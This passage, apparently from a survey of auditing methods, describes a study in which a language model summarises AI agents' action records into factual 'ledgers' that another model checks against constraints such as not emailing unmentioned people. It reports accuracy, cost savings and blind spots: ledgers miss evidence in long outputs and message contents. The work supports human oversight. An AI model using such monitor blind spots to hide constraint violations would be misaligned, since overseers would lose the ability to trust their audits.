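The approach carries over only in part to language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning, such as agents that manage email or book flights. Their states are long texts and their actions can be almost any text, so there is no short list of predicates and actions from which to build rules. An auditor can still check records of what an agent did against written constraints. In *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, October 2026), a language model turned each record into a *ledger*, a short factual account written without knowledge of the constraints. Another copy of the model then checked the ledger against constraints such as "do not email anyone the user has not mentioned". On 900 records, this was at least as accurate as having the same model reread the full record, and significantly more accurate in four of eight sets of constraints.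 Checking eight constraints this way took only about a fifth of the text processing on the longest records. However, the ledgers missed evidence in long outputs and in the content of messages, and a simple program that listed actions by fixed rules did better on some constraints that forbid a single action. A ledger covers only one run, so it can show that an agent broke a constraint but, unlike a rule summary, does not predict what the agent will do in other situations.
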